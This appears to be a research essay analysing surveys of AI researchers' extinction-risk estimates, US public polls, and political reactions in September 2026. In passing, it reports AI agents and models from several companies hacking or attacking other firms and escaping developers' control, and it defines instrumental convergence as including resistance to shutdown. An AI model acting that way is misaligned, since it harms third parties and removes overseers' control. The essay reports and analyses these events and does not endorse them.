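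These are good replies to the idea that people misreported their beliefs, but they are less convincing against the possibility that many people had no definite probability in mind and took a cue from the question. Neither version of the question is neutral. Asking for a percentage may make 5% seem small, just as a list of lightning strikes makes it seem enormous.

The survey's forecasts about the pace of progress give another reason to suspect this. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047. When others were asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the equivalent date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. If a change of wording can move a forecast by seven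 decades, the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk of extinction shouldn't carry much weight.

AI Impacts agrees that the experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. It defends the survey on the more modest ground that people used to say nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and they were wrong. None of the objections to the wording undermines that conclusion, because it requires only that a substantial number of researchers take the risk seriously. A policy that depended on the risk being 5% rather than 1% would need better evidence.

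### Who answers

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey, so nonresponse bias is a concern. How much keener than others would worried researchers have to be to distort the results? Let $s$ be the share of respondents who hold a view, and $q$ the share of all invited researchers who hold it. People with that view must then have responded

$$r=\frac{s/(1-s)}{q/(1-q)}$$

times as often as everyone else. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the true share were only half, $r$ would be about 1.4, for example because 17.5% of the more worried researchers responded and 12.5% of the less worried ones did. It would therefore take only a modest difference in enthusiasm for the median of the whole field to fall below 5%.

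Response rates would have to differ much more for serious concern to be rare among AI researchers. On the same question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. For the true share to be 10%, these people would have to have responded about 5.5 times as often as the rest. The exact median is therefore less certain than the finding that a large minority of AI researchers see a considerable risk.

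AI Impacts took several steps to keep such differences small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents received $50 or an equivalent donation, after payment had clearly raised the response rate in a pilot study. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions on extinction. In the later journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates.

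Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they made up only around a tenth of the people invited, so their low response rate can't have changed the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often than average. Their median estimate of the risk was higher, so the results slightly understated how worried the field is.

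Opinions about the survey could skew the sample more than demographics do. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their views. In 2024 it invited explanations from people who declined. Only twelve responded, and two objected partly to the effects of such research, including campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to other problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to show how common such objections are, but refusals of this kind would remove sceptics from the sample.

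The best evidence against a large bias comes from researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman AI. They had little reason to seek out a survey to spread alarm, and their median was also 5%. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't have produced the headline figure on their own. But if people who have hardly thought about a question give the same median as the whole group, 5% may simply be what technically educated people say about a frightening possibility they can't rule out. That answer would be honest, but it would reflect little expertise in AI.

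### The 3% who name existential risk

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The team surveyed 4,260 researchers who had recently published papers, mostly in universities. Of these, 3,718 wrote a reply, and the team sorted the replies by hand into about 50 categories. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March 2026, but the researchers had answered in June and July 2024.

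| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

With so many categories, every share is small. The categories also separate worries that belong together under the definition of existential risk that AI Impacts used. A researcher who wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" was counted under existential risk, but one who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" was counted in a separate category. Alignment and control, existential risk, and disempowerment together total at most 8.4%. Adding the vaguer categories of "advanced AI" and "safety" would raise that to at most 12%. The true totals may be lower because an answer could belong to up to three categories.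 Not every worry about alignment is a worry about catastrophe, so 12% is surely too high. But on a broad count, losing control of AI would be among the most common worries instead of the sixteenth.

Even the figure of 3.4% is compatible with a median of 5%. A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is already spreading a great deal of misinformation online. She would give 5% as the probability of extinction, but she may well name misinformation as her greatest worry because it is happening now. If every researcher answered as she did, the median would be 5% and nobody would name existential risk.

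In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. It was followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). The researchers who supplied the well-known figures on extinction therefore had much the same top concerns as UCL's respondents.

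Some reports of the UCL result went further than the data. The team's own article, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't show this, because respondents could name only one worry and their other worries weren't recorded. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) treated the greatest worry as the only one. Much like the false headline about 5%, it presents a figure as the share of researchers who hold a belief that the question never measured. The website then offered two interpretations based on this mistake, that money spent on AI alignment should go to present harms or that the 3% are right and everyone else is asleep.

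Someone who wants to alarm the public can cite the mean of 16.2%, which is about the risk of one round of Russian roulette, and someone who wants to reassure it can cite the 3%. Either can also cite the median of 5%. A campaigner may ask who would board a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing, while an executive may say that the typical expert is 95% confident that humanity will be fine.

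The two research teams also criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that demanding probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and the other ways they think about risk. This is a fair criticism of how people use the medians, though the spread of the answers shows much disagreement. AI Impacts replies that UCL's survey had a response rate of only 4%, did not appear to report efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. UCL's paper gives the response rate as 7.6%. The figures differ because 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, 5.3% completed it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis.

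UCL's survey could also have nonresponse bias because its response rate was low, as its authors acknowledge. The bias could run in the other direction, because the survey covered responsibility and public attitudes as well as risk, which may have attracted researchers who care about social questions. The sample also included social scientists who study AI and people from other fields who apply it, so it represents a broader group than the researchers who published at six leading venues.

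UCL's figures can be compared with news coverage. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the 3% with the prominence of existential risk in media and policy. In the 27-country study of news by Allaham and colleagues, which covers the same period, 7.2% of the articles that reported harm from AI mentioned existential risk, about twice the researchers' 3.4%. But the news category included loss of control, so the closer match is the broader total of up to 8.4% of researchers, which removes the gap. The comparison is rough because an article can mention many harms, while each researcher named one. Still, it does not support the claim that newspapers mentioned existential risk far more often than researchers' priorities would justify, at least before late 2024.

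### Changes over time

The publicity of 2023 apparently did not make AI researchers more afraid of extinction. The release of ChatGPT, the one-sentence statement on extinction and many doomsday headlines came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the first version of the direct question, the mean answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% both times. On the general question, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

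The later survey included four additional venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. On average, the same researchers did not become more worried about superhuman AI, even though their estimate of when machines would probably outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

A more recent survey concerns policy instead of probabilities. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced models). Sandle concluded that unease about the pace of development was no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners.

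In the 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said that slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted faster progress. The 35% is not directly comparable with the newer figure of over 50%, which is about frontier AI and includes people who want to stop it. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general and assumed that any change would affect all projects equally. A researcher might want both faster progress in medical AI and a halt to the race for superintelligence. Opinion may well have moved, given how much AI has advanced since 2023, but only repeating the same question with a similar sample could show by how much.

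Support for slowing down also doesn't measure p(doom). Some researchers may want a slower pace because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, and others may expect a catastrophe but think a slowdown would only help less careful competitors.

### Which experts?

A journalist who writes "experts believe" can change the number greatly by choosing different experts, without misquoting anyone.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
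|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Eleven prominent people listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Various definitions of doom | 20% |
| AI safety leaders | Existential catastrophe | 25% |
| Audience at the Harvard event, before it began | Extinction or similar disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded | In the 40–60% range |

Because Kestin and Soares had adapted the question from the 2023 survey, the Harvard audience's answers show how much selection can matter, even though the audience were not experts.

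Selection affects the professional groups as well. People rarely make a career of AI safety unless they already think the danger is serious, so a high median risk estimate among the field's leaders is unsurprising. Researchers at AI conferences are also a selected group, because someone nearly certain that AI would kill everyone would probably not spend their career making it more capable. The safety leaders have presumably studied the arguments about catastrophe more closely, while the conference authors include more people with no professional interest in a high estimate. We can't tell from either fact which group is closer to the truth.

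According to its *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

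The 61% combines a belief about the risk with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so it doesn't necessarily indicate great alarm. It includes someone who puts the risk at 2% and would tolerate 1%, but not someone who puts it at 20% and would tolerate 30%. The catastrophe also need not be extinction. The specialists answered before recent incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models during cybersecurity work, and the report's lead author was sure that these incidents would have influenced the results.

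One possible reason experts disagree so much about AI risk is that many of them don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find patterns in their beliefs, and noted that the online debate had turned tribal, with each side calling the other names. According to Intelligibberish, 78% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. This idea is central to many arguments for existential risk.

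In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave only somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought less. If people gave low estimates mainly because they didn't know such arguments, the difference should be much larger. Even this difference could arise because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. At Harvard, people already familiar with the arguments did not arrive with higher estimates than newcomers.

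Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive don't explain much of the disagreement about risk either. Among AI safety leaders, those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Two people can both expect superhuman AI in five years and still disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

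In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet most respondents to the same survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Some respondents must have thought either that other people feared the wrong things or that people who worry about AI are far more certain of disaster than the respondents themselves were.

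## Polls of the public: wording, trends and the September 2026 news

Pollsters who asked Americans in 2025 and 2026 whether AI might wipe out humanity got results ranging from 27% to 73%. Most of that range probably comes from differences between the questions. Concern did rise between early 2025 and spring 2026, but the published polls can't show whether the news of September 2026 raised it further.

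### Five recent results

Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the lowest figure, from a poll for the online magazine The Argument. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest. Three polls fall between them: a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, YouGov's *AI* (2026), and a poll for the news site Politico, which reached many readers through reports such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the table, quotation marks show the exact words of a question, and the other descriptions are paraphrases.

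| Poll | Dates and sample | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
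| Politico | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026; adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

No two of these polls asked the same question, so the table is weak evidence of a rapid rise in fear. The two highest figures are also the two most recent, but the 53% is older than both the 27% and the 45%.

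### "Likely" and "concerned"

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that people asked how concerned they are about extinction may answer based on how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who puts the risk at only 2% could therefore reasonably answer "very concerned".

The choice between "likely" and "concerned" can explain only part of the 46-point range in the results. The two "likely" results average 40% and the two "concerned" results average 59%, a difference of 19 points. Results for the same word also differ, by 26 points for "likely" and 28 for "concerned."

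YouGov ran a better test in April 2023, when it asked the same 1,000 people both questions. Of these, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that it would. The difference was much larger for an act of God, which 62% considered likely but only 42% were concerned about, so people can evidently tell the two questions apart. Some may have wanted to sound consistent, so the difference for AI could be larger when separate groups answer. On this evidence, the choice of word accounts for between 2 and 19 of the 46 points.

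Time limits seem to matter more. YouGov's question has none, so its results include people who expect AI to end humanity in a thousand years. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults in the same month and estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The remaining gap, between 22% and YouGov's 44%, may come from the lack of a time limit in YouGov's question or from the different answer options.

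Quinnipiac's high figure may be partly due to its cautious wording. Someone who is sure humanity would survive a conflict with AI can still be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, but has less reason to be concerned that it "will cause the end of the human race".

Undecided people also affect the comparison. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 18% chose "not sure", while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Leaving out these respondents raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74%, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20.

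Naming a cause also makes people more concerned. In its 2023 poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. Then 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, although anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the end of the human race in general. AI researchers made the same kind of mistake when they gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction through AI in general. In early 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who said so about AI a few weeks later, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

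Some people express concern about almost any danger on a list. In the 2023 poll, a quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and a tenth were concerned about all nine dangers. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list, only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. So in April 2023 a journalist could have reported public fear of extinction from AI as 46%, 22%, 9% or 4%.

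Even when a poll asks for a number, whether the public seems more or less worried than AI researchers depends on which summary of the answers we use. In another Rethink Priorities study, the public's most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, and the median was about 15%. The AI researchers' figure was 5%.

### Where the 63% came from

The 63% figure that circulated in mid-September came from the Politico poll, which the London firm Public First conducted online and which had a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, gives separate figures for the two lowest answers.

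| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Small | 15% |
| None | 7% |

The remaining 15% did not answer. Sputnik added the top four rows and reported that 78% saw some risk. Adding only the top three gives 63%, and adding only the top two gives 37%.

None of these labels stands for a specific probability. An AI researcher who gives the median estimate of 5% might call the risk "small", because 5% is low, or "significant", because the outcome is human extinction. The 63% therefore can't show whether the public is more pessimistic than researchers.

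"Almost certain" is easier to compare, because at most about 9% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a probability of 90% or more. If the 17% meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, this extreme position is at least about twice as common among the public as among the researchers. But some may have meant only that AI almost certainly could do so, which is a statement about its power rather than a prediction.

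In the same poll, about half of the respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Most respondents therefore did not share Karl Bode's view that the September warnings were advertising, though this doesn't show that he is wrong.

### One question since April 2023

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, but YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race for years. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, and the 2025 figures come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and a YouGov article (2025).

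| Interviews | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

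The larger survey of April 2023 might have primed people to worry. Just before the question on extinction, it asked about a proposed pause in AI development and quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the smaller survey, YouGov asked about the pause later and first let people say that extinction through AI was impossible. The result was the same, so the 46% does not seem to depend on the earlier questions.

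Concern then fell by ten points, although AI became much more capable over the same period. The open letter and the doomsday headlines of 2023 may have raised concern only temporarily. But the series has no reading from before the letter, so concern may already have been just as high.

The later rise from 37% to 45% is unlikely to be chance, because it is larger than the margin of error for the difference, about 5.5 points. It happened months before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. It only returned concern to its level of three years earlier, which the figures since 2024 don't show.

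In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had hardly changed (45% and 44%). The summary gives neither the interview dates nor a national figure. YouGov had published the article by 15 September, and its article number is lower than that of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which discusses that week's warnings. Staff may therefore have started work on it before the warnings, which makes interviews before 8 September somewhat more likely.

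Concern in the whole country was no higher in April 2026 than in April 2023. If concern among liberals had already reached 61% by April 2026, concern among people who are neither liberal nor conservative must have fallen sharply to offset the rise. It seems more likely that much of the increase among liberals came after April, though sampling error could explain part of it. Even if the increase did come after April, anything that happened in the next five months could have caused it.

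### Did the September coverage move opinion?

The polls of late September are poor evidence that the news changed public opinion, because most of the widely quoted figures have no comparable earlier figure. For example, the difference between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show a change in opinion, because the two polls worded their questions differently.

Quinnipiac asked one question in both its March and September polls. In the poll published on 30 September, 53% said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from its poll of 30 March. Three weeks of alarming news, including Coxon's thread, therefore did not noticeably worsen people's overall judgement of AI in their own lives. Fear of extinction may still have risen, since experiments with headlines found that warnings of catastrophe made people rate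 AI as more capable of causing one.

How large would a rise have to be before a poll could detect it? YouGov's figure went up by 8 points in the 13 months to April 2026. If concern had kept rising at that rate for another five and a half months, it would have reached

$$45+5.5\times\frac{8}{13}\approx 48\%$$

by mid-September without any viral thread. With about 1,100 people in each survey, the margin of error for the change is about 5.4 points. A September result below about 54% would therefore be hard to distinguish from a continuation of the earlier trend. A thread that frightened one American in thirty would leave no clear trace in a poll of this size.

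A larger jump would still have several possible causes, and a poll can't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the incidents that made it believable. Interviews for the Politico poll began five days after Coxon's thread. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by then Dario Amodei had also published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to slow down together, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed it. There were also news reports of OpenAI's agents attacking another company. Quinnipiac's introduction to its own results referred to warnings about "rogue AI agents", not to the resignation.

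Other concerns about AI had been growing for longer. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits. Views of AI had therefore become negative at least six months before the thread.

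Fear for one's own job is a less convincing explanation for the rise in concern about extinction. In YouGov's surveys, the share of workers concerned about losing their job or hours to AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. Over the same period, concern about extinction fell and then recovered.

Electricity bills and data centres may also have turned people against AI companies. In Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026), 60% said that their household energy costs had risen over the past year. The question did not mention AI, so the result shows only that many people had rising costs that they could blame on data centres. The polls that Lichtenberg collected show that opposition to data centres was already widespread. People who distrust AI companies may be more willing to believe that AI could cause human extinction, even if their distrust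 comes from high bills, which are not evidence of that risk. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Exposure to warnings alone does not easily explain the political split. Right-wing news outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones up to late 2024, so if exposure were the main cause, conservatives might have become more worried. Perhaps people are responding to politicians instead. President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction and continued to promote AI, which could have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. The size of the split also depends on the question pollsters ask.

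| Question | Democratic or liberal side | Republican or conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September: concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| Politico, 13–15 September: at least a moderate risk | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September: risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

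The widest gap is in the last row, which comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Its question is also the broadest, covering all risks of AI and not only extinction. A majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, and Trump voters were as likely as Harris voters to call extinction almost certain.

To find out whether the coverage changed minds, a pollster would have had to ask the same people about extinction, jobs and electricity bills in August and again in late September. If only concern about extinction rose, that would point to the warnings or the AI incidents, while a rise in all three would suggest general hostility to AI. Comparing people who saw the thread with those who didn't would be less reliable, since those who saw it probably follow AI more closely. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people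 who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

### Salience

Many people who think AI will probably cause human extinction don't treat it as an important political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters considered extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters considered extinction likely but didn't name AI in their top two.

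These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. So 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of all other voters. The published percentages are rounded, so the two groups may not differ at all. Believing that AI will kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether people considered it a leading issue.

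There are several possible reasons. People may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that no politician can prevent it. Some may never have considered the question before and answered "likely" without much thought. Voters who could pick only two issues would also leave out AI if they ranked it third, after prices and health care. Jain and his colleagues think the danger feels theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. The 2023 Rethink Priorities poll fits this explanation, since 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in daily life.

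An issue's salience can rise quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion rights, but they gave little sign of how much overturning it would hurt Republicans in 2022. The salience of AI may also have risen after September 2026. The Dutch panel study found that news made people aware of ChatGPT more easily than it changed their opinion of it, so we might expect the thread to have affected salience most. But The Argument's poll ended three months before the thread, and no one seems to have published a repeat of its question.

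### Stop, pause or slow down

The answers people can choose from also affect how radical the public appears. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was already good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac's poll in the same month offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development may therefore prefer a slowdown if offered one.

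Both results agree with Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reports that 64% said so in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. They also fit the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Advocates of a ban could still cite the 48%, and opponents the 30%.

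In April 2023, YouGov tested the wording of such a question by giving random thirds of its sample different versions. A question that mentioned only a six-month pause got 57% support. The version that added the technology leaders' warning got 61%, and the one that also included their critics' reply got 60%. With about 333 people per version, the test could easily have missed a difference of seven points. The same wording with only the warning had received 69% support in the larger survey earlier that month, eight points more, perhaps because the surrounding questions were different or because the open letter was more recent news then.

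### How headlines choose

Journalists can make a poll sound more alarming by changing the wording but not the number. Respondents to the Politico poll rated a risk, and the Express Tribune's headline accurately reported that a majority "see risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the rating as fear, and Landymore's headline described it as terror. Quinnipiac's headline described 73% as "concerned", and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) changed this to "fear".

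YouGov's April 2026 survey suggests how much this exaggerates. People could choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 23% chose "scared", compared with 54% for "cautious" and 47% for "concerned". The share choosing "scared" was 22% in March 2025, so it hardly changed while concern about extinction rose by eight points. The share may have risen by mid-September, but the Politico poll's question was about risk, so it could not show that a majority were terrified.

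Headlines can also understate concern. Jain's title says that a quarter of voters think AI "could" end humanity and "don't care". But these voters had called extinction likely, not just possible, and they had only left AI out of their top two issues, which doesn't mean they don't care about it.

Which question a newspaper reports matters as much as the choice of verb. Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A newspaper could accurately have reported that Americans fear misuse more than rogue AI, or that their view of AI in daily life had hardly changed since March, but neither would have been as striking as a threat to human survival.

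Readers may already have been overestimating other people's fear of AI before they saw such headlines. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while the poll's own estimate was 9%. Rethink Priorities notes that some respondents may have hidden their own fears, which would make the guesses more accurate than they appear. If they did not, people were overestimating each other's fear more than three years before the headlines described most of the country as terrified.

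## Records of what policymakers take from coverage and polls

Some political measures that news outlets presented as reactions to Jacob Coxon's resignation thread were already under way when he posted it. The thread did affect what some politicians talked about and whom they wanted to question. But politicians who warn about AI tend to cite security incidents and famous people. They don't always describe surveys and polls accurately.

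### September 2026 in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| 7 September | ControlAI publishes a bill to ban superintelligence, which it drafted for the British MP Alex Sobel |
| 8 September | The British government declines to back the bill, and Sobel introduces it. Coxon posts his thread that evening, Pacific time |
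| 9 September | Senator Ted Cruz and several Democrats express alarm |
| 10 September | President Trump and a senior Pentagon official play down the danger |
| 11 September | More than 70 British MPs and peers ask the prime minister to support Sobel's bill |
| 15 September | Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, writes that public concern has "multiplied" |
| 22 September | City AM reports that Parliament has summoned four AI companies to an urgent hearing |
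| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |

The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. In a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the two sponsors cited recent cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other companies, and the AI developers' own promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. The sponsors did not mention any polls or p(doom) estimates.

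Coxon posted his thread five days later. Lichtenberg nevertheless listed Sanders's work on a pause among the political responses that came within about 48 hours of the thread. The report was narrowly accurate, since Sanders had not yet introduced the bill, but a reader could easily conclude that the thread had prompted the bill. *Time* had already covered the bills in both countries on the morning of 8 September, American time, in Perrigo (2026), *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

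Lichtenberg's list also included a Labour MP's proposal to ban "out-of-control" models. If he meant Sobel's bill, the thread can't have caused it, because Coxon posted on 9 September, London time, after Sobel had proposed the bill. Sobel had announced in PoliticsHome that he would table a bill in September, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) appeared the day before he tabled it. The government's refusal to back a ban also came before the thread. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported it on the afternoon of 8 September.

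The letter of 11 September came after the thread, but it does not show that support in Parliament had grown. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that ControlAI published the letter and that 15 former ministers were among those who signed it. In January, a member of the House of Lords had said that more than 100 parliamentarians already backed ControlAI's campaign, which included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence.

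Some American politicians also used the attention to promote proposals they already had. Axios reported that Representative Ted Lieu "renewed" his push for an AI kill switch. Representative Don Beyer hoped the warnings would help his colleagues see the need for regulation, which suggests he already saw it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern of advocates keeping their solutions ready and waiting for an event that makes others pay attention. A viral post can therefore affect when a bill gets a hearing without changing its contents.

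### Reactions that did follow the thread

Cruz's reaction is better evidence of an effect, because he was one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI. By the afternoon of 9 September he had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks" during a television appearance. Cruz chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's own AI safety researchers work, so his support could matter a lot. But his television remarks commit him to very little, and he may also have been reacting to the summer's hacking incidents.

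In Britain, Byrne wrote to the director of the government's AI Security Institute that public concern over badly governed AI development had "multiplied". *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Byrne cited Coxon's resignation and warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Byrne's committee also invited Coxon to give evidence. A week later, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reported that both companies had been summoned.

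Coxon's thread gave no probability, but by then he had told the BBC that there was a "strong chance" that everyone could die very soon unless AI development slowed down. MPs who knew only the interview would have heard a more extreme version of his view than people who had read only the thread.

On 10 September, Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. The same day, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he expected the free market and cooperation between industry and government to limit the harm. Michael's department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. This gave him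 other reasons to be unimpressed by Anthropic's researchers, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

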